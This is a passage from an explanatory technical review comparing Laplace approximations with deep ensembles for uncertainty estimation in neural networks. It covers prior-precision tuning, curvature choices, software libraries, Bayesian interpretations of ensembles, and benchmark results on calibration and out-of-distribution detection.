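where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The formula comes from replacing the logistic function with the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, stretched so that the two have the same slope at zero. The average of that function over a Gaussian has an exact answer, and converting back gives the result above.

A logit with mean 4 and no variance gives a confidence of σ(4) = 0.98. With a variance of 10, the mean is divided by √(1 + 3.93) = 2.22, and the confidence falls to σ(1.80) = 0.86. This divisor acts like a temperature that depends on the input.

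A last-layer example shows where such a variance comes from. Suppose a network has two features, with weights 2 and 0 and a prior precision of 1. The training data contribute a curvature of 9 for the weight on feature one and none for the weight on feature two, so the weights have variances of 1/10 and 1. Now compare two photographs:

| Features | Mean logit | Variance of the logit | Confidence |
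|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.0 | 4 | 2²/10 = 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 and 3.1 | 4 | 2²/10 + 3.1² = 10.0 | 0.86 |

The trained network gives both photographs the same logit, but the Laplace approximation separates them because feature two never varied in the training data.

The multiclass version of the formula divides each logit by a square-root term that depends on that logit's variance, then applies the softmax. It ignores correlation between logits and can change the predicted class. For example, logits of 4 and 3 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.8 and 3, which reverses their order. The binary formula cannot change the predicted class because it never moves a probability across 0.5.

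### Setting the prior precision

In the photograph example, the second weight's variance comes entirely from the prior. If the trained weights stay the same, the confidence for the photograph with features 2.0 and 3.1 is 0.96 when λ is 10 instead of 1, and 0.66 when λ is 0.1. The confidence for the other photograph stays at 0.98. The choice of λ therefore matters most for inputs unlike the training data, which are often the ones a user worries about.

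Large networks have many weight-space directions where the variance is 1/λ, because the rank of the GGN is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the rank is at most 500,000, so a network with two million weights has at least 1.5 million such directions.

Most users tune λ after training, and the best value may differ from the weight decay. Changing λ changes the prior, so the trained weights are, strictly speaking, no longer at the peak of the posterior. Users often try several values and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data. Daxberger and colleagues report an earlier finding that this tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers. A proposed fix also favors values of λ that give high entropy on a set of OOD inputs, so the user has to guess in advance what unfamiliar data will look like.

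The marginal likelihood needs no held-out data. It is the probability that the model assigned to the training labels before seeing them, averaged over the prior, and the Laplace approximation gives an estimate of it almost for free:

ln p(D) ≈ Σ_n ln p(y_n|x_n,w_MAP) − (λ/2)‖w_MAP‖² − ½ Σ_i ln(1 + g_i/λ)

The g_i are the eigenvalues of the data part of the curvature. The middle term penalises a large λ, because a tight prior makes the trained weights improbable. The last term penalises a small λ, because a very wide prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that the data rule out. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

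λ = (1/‖w_MAP‖²) Σ_i g_i/(g_i + λ)

Each term in the sum is close to 1 if the data determine that direction much more firmly than the prior does, and close to 0 if they do not, so the sum is a rough count of the well-determined directions. With 1,000 such directions and ‖w_MAP‖² = 200, λ is 5.

Users can also tune λ during training, by rebuilding the Laplace approximation every few epochs and moving λ towards a higher marginal likelihood. This online version changes the trained network itself, so it is not post hoc. Regression has a further setting, the noise variance. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) fitted a small network to a noisy sine wave and applied a linearised last-layer Laplace approximation. Maximising the marginal likelihood over λ alone gave an NLL of 1.53, and tuning the noise variance as well reduced it to 0.48.

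### The 2021 default and the evidence behind it

Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that had not worked at all. They recommended a post hoc Laplace approximation over the last layer, with a GGN in KFAC form, and made it the default in their software. The software sets λ by marginal likelihood and uses the probit formula for classification. A prediction then needs a single pass through the network.

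They preferred the last layer to the whole network because post hoc approximations over all the weights tended to underfit and took more computation. The online version, however, worked reliably only over all the weights. Its usefulness depended on how good the starting network was. For CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images), good training settings were already known, and the online version only matched the post hoc one. Without augmentation, the online version could do better.

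For the form of the curvature, they trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with the online method and measured OOD detection on three sets of handwritten characters:

| Curvature | NLL | Accuracy | OOD AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 0.282 | 89.9% | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 89.8% | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

KFAC matched the full matrix on NLL and accuracy in half the time, which supports recommending it. But it lost most of the full matrix's advantage in OOD detection, so a user who cares mainly about unusual inputs might reasonably prefer the full matrix. The GGN tended to score better on ordinary test data and the empirical Fisher on OOD data, so the paper includes a second version for use under distribution shift, with a full empirical Fisher over the last layer.

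The evidence for the default comes from experiments on small images with modestly sized networks, but the default has lasted quite well. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described last-layer versions as the most practical kind. *CLAPS* (2025), a method for building prediction intervals in regression, uses a last-layer Laplace approximation that weights each example according to its estimated noise.

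### Software and larger networks

Daxberger and colleagues released laplace-torch, a library for networks written in PyTorch. A user loads a trained network, chooses which weights the approximation covers and the form of curvature, computes that curvature in a pass over the training data, tunes λ and then predicts. Two other packages calculate the curvature, so at its release the library offered only the approximations that those packages supported.

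The laplax library of Weber and colleagues brings the method to JAX, another framework for numerical computing, and is designed mainly for researchers who want to change parts of it. It never has to build the curvature matrix, because it needs only the matrix's product with a vector v. It can compute this product from right to left as Jᵀ(Λ(Jv)), using automatic differentiation and storing only vectors. An iterative algorithm uses such products to find the directions of highest curvature, and all other directions get the prior's variance. When Weber and colleagues published laplax in 2025, it did not yet have its own KFAC.

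Their sine-wave experiment also compared linearised and sampled predictions. These are the NLLs after tuning λ and the noise variance:

| Curvature | Linearised | Sampled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, full | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| All weights, full | 0.51 | 3.44 |
| All weights, low-rank | 0.50 | 2.87 |
| All weights, diagonal | 2.58 | 2.50 |

Sampling did little harm in the last layer, where the network is already linear in the weights, but a lot of harm elsewhere. The diagonal approximation did badly either way. This is a single toy problem, but the pattern is what we would expect from the argument about linearisation.

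For much larger networks, Antorán Cabiscol draws samples from the Gaussian without ever inverting the curvature. The method draws a random target ε_n for each training example, from a Gaussian with covariance Λ_n⁻¹, and a random weight vector w₀ from the prior. It then uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent to find the z that minimises

½ Σ_n (J_n z − ε_n)ᵀ Λ_n (J_n z − ε_n) + (λ/2)‖z − w₀‖²

The solution is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance exactly H⁻¹. Running the optimisation several times gives several samples z, and the spread of J(x)z over them estimates the uncertainty of the output. Antorán Cabiscol used this to apply the linearised method to ResNet-50, a network with 25 million weights, trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. According to the thesis, nobody had done this at that scale before without assuming that some of the weights were independent.

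Working with training examples instead of weights also avoids the large matrix. The linearised network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between inputs, here J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/λ. The size of the matrix to invert then depends on the number of examples, and a subset of them may be enough. With 3,200 of the CIFAR-10 images, Immer and colleagues got an NLL of 0.555 and an ECE of 1.7%, better than any row of their table above. They attribute the better calibration to the full covariance, which this version uses implicitly, while the others used KFAC.

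### Where the approximation breaks down

The Gaussian depends on how the weights represent the function. In the toy network with output w₁w₂x, the weights 1 and 1 give the same predictions as the weights 0.01 and 100. With noise variance 0.01 and prior precision 1, a last-layer Laplace approximation gives the output at x = 1 a variance of 0.0099 for the weights 1 and 1, but only 0.0001 for the weights 0.01 and 100. Weight decay discourages such unequal pairs, but the problem returns in networks with layers that normalise their inputs. Doubling all the weights that feed into one of these layers leaves the output unchanged and halves the derivatives with respect to those weights. Antorán Cabiscol found that normalisation layers are one reason tuning λ by marginal likelihood goes wrong in modern networks, and proposed a separate prior for each layer.

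Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, traces the underfitting of sampled Laplace approximations to the same cause. In a large network, the weight settings that give the same predictions on the training data form curved surfaces, and a Gaussian with straight axes extends beyond them, as it did in the toy example. Miani instead lets the weights vary only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order, with equal variance in each. The thesis gives two algorithms for using this distribution without storing a large matrix, and another method whose samples follow the curved surfaces. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models. Giving every direction either full variance or none is a drastic simplification, however.

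Training rarely ends at a true minimum. People use random batches and often stop early to avoid overfitting, so the gradient that the derivation sets to zero is not zero. Many users also start from downloaded weights that were trained with a weight decay that does not match the prior. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) does this openly and calls the result a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate".

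The GGN solves part of the problem because it always gives a valid covariance, even far from a minimum. The linearised network's own loss is also convex, so an optimiser can find its true minimum, and the Gaussian can be centred there. Immer and colleagues tried this on their small datasets. On one dataset of handwritten digits, it cut the linearised network's NLL from 0.250 to 0.150, but the original network had scored 0.094. This extra optimisation is also impractical for large networks, because every update needs the derivatives for every training example.

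The 2021 last-layer default also has the weakness of treating the features as certain. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar photograph into the features 2.0 and 0.0 from the example above, the last-layer Gaussian gives it a confidence of 0.98, the same as for a familiar photograph with those features. No choice of λ can change this confidence much, because the data have already determined the only weight that matters. A Gaussian over all the weights, or over a subnetwork that includes weights in the earlier layers, can capture this uncertainty, but it requires the Jacobians and larger covariance that the last-layer version was meant to avoid.

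## What does each method's uncertainty represent?

The coin from earlier came up heads in six of ten flips. A Laplace approximation gives its bias a standard deviation of 0.155 around the most probable value, 0.6. If five people fit the same coin by gradient descent, each from a different first guess, all five end at 0.6 because the loss has a single minimum. This "ensemble" has no spread, and it would have none after only two flips.

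The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble comes entirely from differences between its training runs. The runs end in different places because the loss of a deep network has many minima, but it is not obvious how their spread relates to ignorance about the right model.

### Several modes without width, or one mode with width

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, write the ensemble as an approximation to the posterior:

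p(w|D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m δ(w − w_m)

Here δ is a spike that puts all its probability on one point. If we train each member with weight decay, w_m is a mode (a local peak) of the posterior, and averaging over the spikes gives exactly the ensemble's usual formula. The ensemble therefore covers several modes but gives each zero width, whereas the Laplace approximation covers one mode and gives it a width.

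Suppose a posterior has two equally probable modes. For some input, networks in one mode predict values around 2 and networks in the other predict values around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each mode. The full epistemic variance is the variance within the modes plus the variance between them, 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. An ensemble with one member in each mode gives 1, and a Laplace approximation around either mode gives 0.25. The Laplace approximation's mean prediction is also 2 or 4, while the full posterior's is 3. However, two ensemble members have an even chance of landing in the same mode, where they would agree completely. The chance that five members all land in the same mode is 1 in 16.

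Hoffmann and Elster point out that the missing width often hardly affects predictions of the next observation, because noise makes up most of the total variance. In the regression example from the section on ensembles, the noise variance was 0.25 and the variance between members was 0.032, so doubling the epistemic part would raise the total by only 11%. But for a scientist who wants the underlying curve rather than the next noisy reading, the variance would double. Hoffmann and Elster therefore widen each spike into a Gaussian, and a later section covers this combination.

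### Do independently trained networks really differ?

Very different weights can give the same predictions, as the toy network with output w₁w₂x showed. Distance between weights is therefore not evidence that two networks disagree. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement directly, as the share of test images that two networks classify differently.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" reports experiments on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeats some of them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Snapshots from late in a single training run had similar weights and mostly made the same predictions. Networks from different random starts had nearly orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed far more. The starting weights and the order of the training batches both contributed to these differences, but the starting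 weights contributed more.

*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* also sampled networks around a single solution by moving in random directions from it, applying dropout, and drawing weights from two Gaussians, one diagonal and one low-rank, fitted to the last steps of the training run. All four methods produced networks whose predictions were similar to the original solution's, even when their weights were far from it.

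Disagreement is only useful if the networks are also accurate, since anyone can make two networks disagree by damaging one of them. Fort and colleagues worked out limits for this trade-off. If two ten-class networks are each right 90% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, they disagree on about 19% of images:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 = 0.189

The last term covers images that both networks get wrong but label differently. Randomly changing 19% of the first network's predicted labels would produce the same disagreement, but accuracy would fall to 73%. Independently trained networks had a much better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than samples around one solution, although they did not reach the upper limit. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

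The differences also showed up on unfamiliar inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, they drew five networks by each method and measured disagreement as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did, with a sum that equals five times the mutual information:

| Source of the five networks | Summed divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
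| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

This is good evidence that ensembles find variety that local sampling misses. It is weaker evidence about Laplace approximations, because Fort and colleagues did not test them. They fitted their Gaussians to the optimiser's path at the end of training, while a Laplace covariance is based on the curvature of the loss and can be very wide in flat directions.

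Modes are also less separate than the term suggests. A straight line between two independent solutions crosses a region of high loss, but earlier studies had found curved paths along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy remained fairly constant while the predictions gradually changed. The solutions are more like distant points in one winding valley than isolated pits, and a Gaussian around any one solution covers only a short stretch of the valley.

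### Confidence far from the data

Multiplying an input by a growing factor drives the softmax confidence of an ordinary ReLU network towards 100%, as described in the first section. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this for two-class networks, even if it covers only the last layer.

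For large enough s, the input stays in one linear region, so the last-layer features are φ(sx) = s·a + b, with fixed vectors a and b. The logit then has mean and variance

μ = s·w_MAPᵀa + constant

v = φᵀΣφ = s²·aᵀΣa + smaller terms

The probit formula divides μ by √(1 + πv/8). The mean grows in proportion to s, and so does the square root, so s cancels in the limit:

μ / √(1 + πv/8) → w_MAPᵀa / √((π/8)·aᵀΣa)

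The confidence levels off below 1. Whatever the direction, it cannot end up higher than

σ(‖w_MAP‖ / √((π/8)·v_min))

where v_min is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. When the Gaussian covers all the weights, a similar bound holds, because the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights also grow with s.

How much this helps depends on the direction in which the features grow. The photograph example in the last section had last-layer weights of 2 and 0, with variances of 0.1 and 1. The table shows the confidence as both features grow together, as (s, s), and as only the first grows, as (s, 0). The trained network's logit is 2s in both cases.

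| s | Trained network | Laplace, features (s, s) | Laplace, features (s, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.9999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.954 | 0.99996 |

In the last column the theorem still holds, but a limit of 0.99996 is too close to 1 to be useful. The data tightly constrain the weight on feature one, and more data would push the limit closer to 1. A wider prior lowers the limit in directions that the data do not tightly constrain, but it also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs.

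Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments show both effects. They trained a classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on images of random noise with the pixel values multiplied by 100. The trained network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on the noise, and a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. But mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had chosen the prior partly to give high entropy on random noise, so the noise images in the test resembled the inputs used for tuning.

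The proof does not extend to more than two classes. In experiments with ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer approximation reduced a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. An MNIST network's mean confidence stayed at 99.9% with the last-layer approximation, but a KFAC approximation over all the weights reduced it to 55.6%. The gains were much smaller on realistic unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

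An ensemble has no comparable guarantee. The theorem about ReLU networks applies to each member separately, so each member gives some class a probability close to 1 far from the data. The averaged probability of a class therefore approaches the share of members that predict it. If all five members predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence approaches 100%. If they split four to one, it approaches 80%, and all of the entropy, 0.50 nats, counts as epistemic because each member's own entropy approaches zero. So an ensemble is uncertain far from the data only where its members happen to predict different classes, and nothing in the training makes them do so.

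### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the ensemble as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks. When it then outperformed most methods labelled "Bayesian", many researchers concluded that Bayesian deep learning did not work. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) object strongly to that conclusion in their blog post *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They argue that every Bayesian method for deep networks is approximate, so methods should be judged by how closely they approximate the predictive integral.

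Their argument treats averaging as numerical integration. Using more than perhaps 10 to 100 settings of the weights is impractical, so each one should lie where the posterior has a lot of mass and should add a function that the others lack. Independent training runs do both, whereas several samples from a single basin mostly give similar functions. On this view, the points need not be random draws from the posterior, since a few random draws might be redundant.

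Wilson and Izmailov support this with a small regression problem, where they could closely approximate the true integral with 5,000 Monte Carlo samples. The ensemble's prediction came steadily closer to it as they added members, up to 50. A variational approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior during training, hardly improved with more samples and was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. They also rank the Laplace approximation below the ensemble, but they did not test it in this example. They base the ranking on the argument that any Gaussian is confined to one basin.

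One common objection to treating deep ensembles as Bayesian is that ensembles combine models to make a richer one, whereas Bayesian averaging only represents uncertainty about which single model is right. With enough data, a Bayesian average narrows to one model. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble does too.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, give a reason to doubt that reply. They prove that, under idealised training with no noise, the probability that an ensemble member ends at a given minimum equals the share of random starts that lead there, regardless of how well that minimum fits the data. Suppose two minima have the same curvature, the total loss is 2 units lower at the first, and half of all starts lead to each. The posterior gives the first minimum a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.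 With twice as much data, the gap would be about 4 units and the probability 0.98. The ensemble's probabilities would stay at one half each, however many members it has. The ensemble narrows to one model only if the worse minimum disappears or starts no longer lead to it.

Wild and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". The theorem assumes that the minima are separate points, which they acknowledge is a simplification for deep networks. The objection is also weaker if most of the minima that training reaches fit about equally well.

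They also tested whether the difference matters in practice. Adding the right amount of random noise to each training run makes the members converge to draws from the posterior. A further term that pushes members apart makes it less likely that several of them settle in the same minimum. Wild and colleagues proved that both versions converge to a well-defined target, which the plain ensemble does not. On eight small regression datasets, though, no version was consistently better:

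| Dataset | Plain ensemble | With noise | With noise and repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.83 | 2.43 | 4.01 |
| Protein | 11.22 | 43.20 | 48.80 |
| Wine | 14.65 | 13.73 | 7.13 |

These are NLLs, so lower is better. Wild and colleagues explain the lack of a pattern with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. They started 20 members at random, and 16 of them each ended up alone in a minimum, in nearly the same place under all three methods. Noise and repulsion can hardly redistribute 20 members over 2,000 minima. At the ensemble sizes people use, then, the alternatives' theoretical advantage over the plain ensemble may make little difference.

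D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) had earlier proposed repulsive ensembles of a different kind, which steer the members towards the Bayesian posterior. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Pearce and colleagues (2020), change the weight decay instead. Each member draws its own anchor a_m from the prior, and its penalty becomes

(λ/2)‖w − a_m‖²

In the photograph example, feature two never varied in the training data, so ordinary weight decay pulls its weight to zero. Five members with the same features would all end with that weight at zero, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about it, even though the training data provide no evidence about its value. With anchors, each member keeps its own draw from the prior, so the weight has a variance of 1/λ = 1 across members, the same as in the Laplace approximation.

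The argument over how to classify deep ensembles has continued. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) places them within empirical Bayes, a branch of Bayesian statistics in which the data also determine the prior.

### Long Monte Carlo runs as a reference

Comparing each method with the true posterior would be more informative than arguing about names. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to produce that reference for realistic network architectures in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples by simulating a particle sliding over the posterior surface, and ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-10 they collected 720 samples from three independent chains. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the whole training set, and the full run needed as much computation as 60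 million ordinary training epochs.

The HMC average had better accuracy and NLL than an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than a simple variational Gaussian's were, which supports Wilson and Izmailov, but they still clearly differed from HMC's. Izmailov and colleagues did not include a Laplace approximation in the comparison.

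They did expect Gaussian methods to miss much of the posterior. Samples from a single HMC chain made diverse predictions, and running several chains added only a little diversity. On a two-dimensional slice through weight space, samples from one chain appeared to lie in separate peaks, although a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. The region of good solutions therefore seems to be connected and oddly shaped, which fits the winding low-loss paths that Fort and colleagues followed. It also means that a sampler that travels far enough can produce diverse predictions without new random starts.

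There are several reasons to be careful with this reference:

- The chains had not fully converged. Across chains, 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights failed it badly.
- The networks differ from those people usually train. Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation, and replaced the usual normalisation and activation functions with ones that suit HMC.
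- Wenzel and colleagues (2020) had found that the exact posterior predicts worse than a single trained network, and that artificially sharpening it helps. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code and traced this mostly to data augmentation, which breaks the usual Bayesian reading of the loss. Most image classifiers do train with augmentation, so it's unclear which posterior is the right reference for them.
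- On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC did worse than all the other methods. At high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network beat it.

The last result matters most for choosing a baseline. Approximating the Bayesian average more closely can make a method less reliable, at least when the test data have shifted, as Wilson and Izmailov concede in their post.

### Randomness in training and randomness in the data

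Jain and Bates arrived at a different account by asking how predictions would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with a new training sample and a new random seed. As the section on ensembles described, they estimated how much of this variation comes from the data and how much from the seed. They also compared an ordinary ensemble's mutual information with the seed part, which it should match.

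The test took a lot of training. For CIFAR-10 they made 25 reweighted versions of the dataset and trained 25 networks on each, 625 in all. The ensemble's estimate was between 84% and 98% of the seed part on average, and the two ranked test inputs in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Combining their ratios gives a rough idea of how much of the total an ensemble captures:

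| Dataset | Seed part as share of total | Ensemble's estimate as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 77% | 71% |
| News articles | 73% | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 60% | 51% |

Jain and Bates take this as a justification for ensembles, since the total is an estimate of the Bayesian mutual information. They prove that with a lot of data the estimate becomes exact, and for two classes it approaches

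I ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1 − p))

where Var(p) is the variance of the predicted probability from one training sample to another. For a coin this is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 after 1,000 flips, in line with the figure in the first section.

If one setting of the weights were right, as the theory assumes, and training approached it as data accumulated, the random seed would make no difference, and the part of the ensemble's uncertainty that comes from the seed would be zero. Yet that part is the larger one on all four datasets, so the theorem cannot explain why disagreement between seeds should equal Bayesian uncertainty. The experiments do show that an ensemble measures how much the answer depends on the seed.

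Under the same formula, the Laplace approximation looks like the ensemble's complement. Its covariance estimates how the fitted weights would vary between training sets. In the coin example, the Laplace variance of 0.024 equals the variance of the observed frequency over repeated sets of ten flips, 0.6 × 0.4/10. For a deep network, the covariance estimates this variation around one solution and ignores the other solutions that training might have reached. Jain and Bates suggest putting the Laplace covariance into their formula, which would give epistemic uncertainty without sampling, but they have not tested this.

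### Different totals from the same data

If the two methods measure different things, their uncertainty estimates should differ on the same inputs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) found large differences between a ten-member ensemble and ten samples from a Laplace approximation on pictures of rectangles, which a network had to classify as tall or wide.

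The first test used rectangles that came closer and closer to being squares. These are ambiguous for any model, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. It rose roughly as expected for the ensemble but hardly changed for the Laplace approximation, whose uncertainty was mostly epistemic. The second test used random polygons, which belong to neither class. Total uncertainty rose for both methods, but it was about five times higher for the Laplace approximation. Almost all of the Laplace increase was epistemic, while the ensemble's was split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

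The factor of five should not count as evidence that either method is better. The prior precision λ sets the width of the Laplace approximation, and an ensemble has no equivalent setting, so a different λ could well have changed the ratio. A user cannot take a threshold chosen for one method, such as "send the scan to a doctor if the uncertainty exceeds 0.3", and apply it to the other.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also unreliable within each method. Wimmer and colleagues trained both methods on between 1% and 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise in the images stayed the same, but the aleatoric estimate fell as data were added in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, all except the Laplace approximation on MNIST. With little data, the aleatoric estimate includes some epistemic uncertainty.

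They also question mutual information itself. When entropy is measured in bits, a fair coin has an entropy of 1. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely knows nothing about it, but has an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.28 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72. Someone who is sure that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails knows much more, yet has the maximum epistemic uncertainty of 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidate models more than ignorance. This affects ensembles in particular. Five members that all give a probability of 0.5 have no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, even if they do so because the input is unlike anything in their training data.

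## Which method scored better in direct comparisons?

In most published tests that ran both methods on the same task, the deep ensemble had better accuracy and NLL, while the Laplace approximation needed a fraction of the computation. The gap in scores varies a lot, and much of the variation comes from the Laplace approximation, which has more settings to get wrong.

### Telling unfamiliar images apart

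In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues argued that Laplace approximations perform about as well as more popular methods with much less computation. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger residual network on CIFAR-10, comparing a five-member ensemble with two versions of the Laplace approximation that covered only the last layer. Their recommended default used KFAC curvature, and the version for shifted data used a full empirical Fisher matrix.

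For OOD detection, they showed the CIFAR-10 networks house numbers, photographs of scenes, and images from CIFAR-100. These are the averages over the three sets:

| Method | Mean confidence on OOD images | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Five-member ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, shift-robust | 55.7% | 0.924 |

The shift-robust Laplace version had by far the lowest confidence on unfamiliar images, but it separated them from ordinary ones barely better than the single network it started from. Out of 100 pairs of one ordinary and one unfamiliar image, the single network ranked about eight in the wrong order, the ensemble six, and the shift-robust version between seven and eight. The ensemble's lead was largest on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.920 for the default Laplace approximation. The ensemble also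 led on MNIST with 0.975, while the two Laplace versions, at 0.962 and 0.964, were level with or slightly below the single network's 0.965.

Low confidence and good ranking are different achievements because a method can lower its confidence on everything. Take three ordinary and three unfamiliar images and two imaginary methods:

| | Confidence, ordinary images | Confidence, OOD images | Mean, OOD | AUROC |
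|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Method A | 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.725, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Method B | 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Method A moves every confidence halfway towards 0.5. This lowers its mean confidence on unfamiliar images a lot but keeps the six images in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Method B changes the confidence of a single image and leaves the mean higher than method A does, but it improves that image's place in the order. The shift-robust Laplace approximation behaved mostly like method A, and the ensemble more like method B.

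This is probably because a last-layer Gaussian treats the features as certain. Ensemble members have different features, so their predictions can differ on an image that any one of them would classify confidently.

Low confidence on unfamiliar images still helps a system with a fixed cut-off, such as one that sends every image with confidence below 0.7 to a person. But if the operator sets the cut-off so that, for example, 5% of ordinary images go to a person, the share of unfamiliar images sent depends only on how the images rank by confidence.

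### Calibration on shifted data

Daxberger and colleagues found better results for Laplace when they measured calibration. On ordinary test images, the default version had the lowest ECE and kept the accuracy of the single network. When they rotated the MNIST digits and corrupted the CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts, the default version stayed competitive with the ensemble. The shift-robust version did best on these altered images, though its calibration was slightly worse on ordinary ones.

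Some of the shift-robust version's lead may reflect how it was selected, though. Daxberger and colleagues compared many Laplace variants on CIFAR-10 and the same three sets of unfamiliar images used in the later test, and they picked this version because it was the most robust. For every other method, they used the settings its inventors recommended. The default version also came from the Laplace comparison, but it had to perform well on ordinary data too.

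*Laplace Redux* compares both methods on five tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one task, a network trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from others. In another, a network classifies land use in satellite images taken later than its training images. The Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the single network and about as well calibrated as the ensemble, especially on the shifted data.

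This is weaker evidence about ensembles than it seems. Daxberger and colleagues built each ensemble from five networks already released with WILDS for that task. Those networks came from different training methods, some less accurate than others, so the ensembles were not standard deep ensembles. The researchers also tuned the Laplace approximation's prior precision λ to minimise NLL on held-out data, but did no similar tuning for the ensembles. Temperature scaling did about as well as either method on the classification tasks, which suggests that most of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence.

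### What five networks cost

The Laplace approximation is clearly faster than a deep ensemble. Daxberger and colleagues measured running times relative to a single network. The ensemble and two of the other methods took two to five times as long, both to train and to make predictions. The default Laplace approximation added almost no time to either, because it needs one extra pass over the training data and then makes predictions with the probit formula. Sampling the logits instead made predictions only about 20% slower.

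Memory use follows the same pattern. The CIFAR-10 network takes up 11 MB on its own and 12 MB with its default Laplace approximation, while the five-member ensemble takes up 55 MB.

The ratios stay about the same for larger networks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also found no measurable increase in training time from a last-layer Laplace approximation. Its network for satellite images took 150 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so an ensemble of five takes 12.5 hours and a Laplace approximation about 2.5 hours.

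### A larger test on real-world shifts

Seligmann and colleagues ran the broadest of the comparisons, with more than ten methods on CIFAR-10 and six WILDS tasks. They trained their own ensembles, mostly with five members, and followed the official WILDS training recipe. On five of the six WILDS tasks, they fine-tuned a network that others had trained on a different dataset. Their Laplace approximation covered the last layer, usually with KFAC curvature.

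These are the accuracy and NLL on each task. All the rows except the first use shifted data:

| Task | Single network | Ensemble | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 92.5%, 0.30 | 94.4%, 0.17 | 92.4%, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, heaviest corruption | 68.9%, 1.49 | 73.3%, 0.94 | 69.0%, 1.43 |
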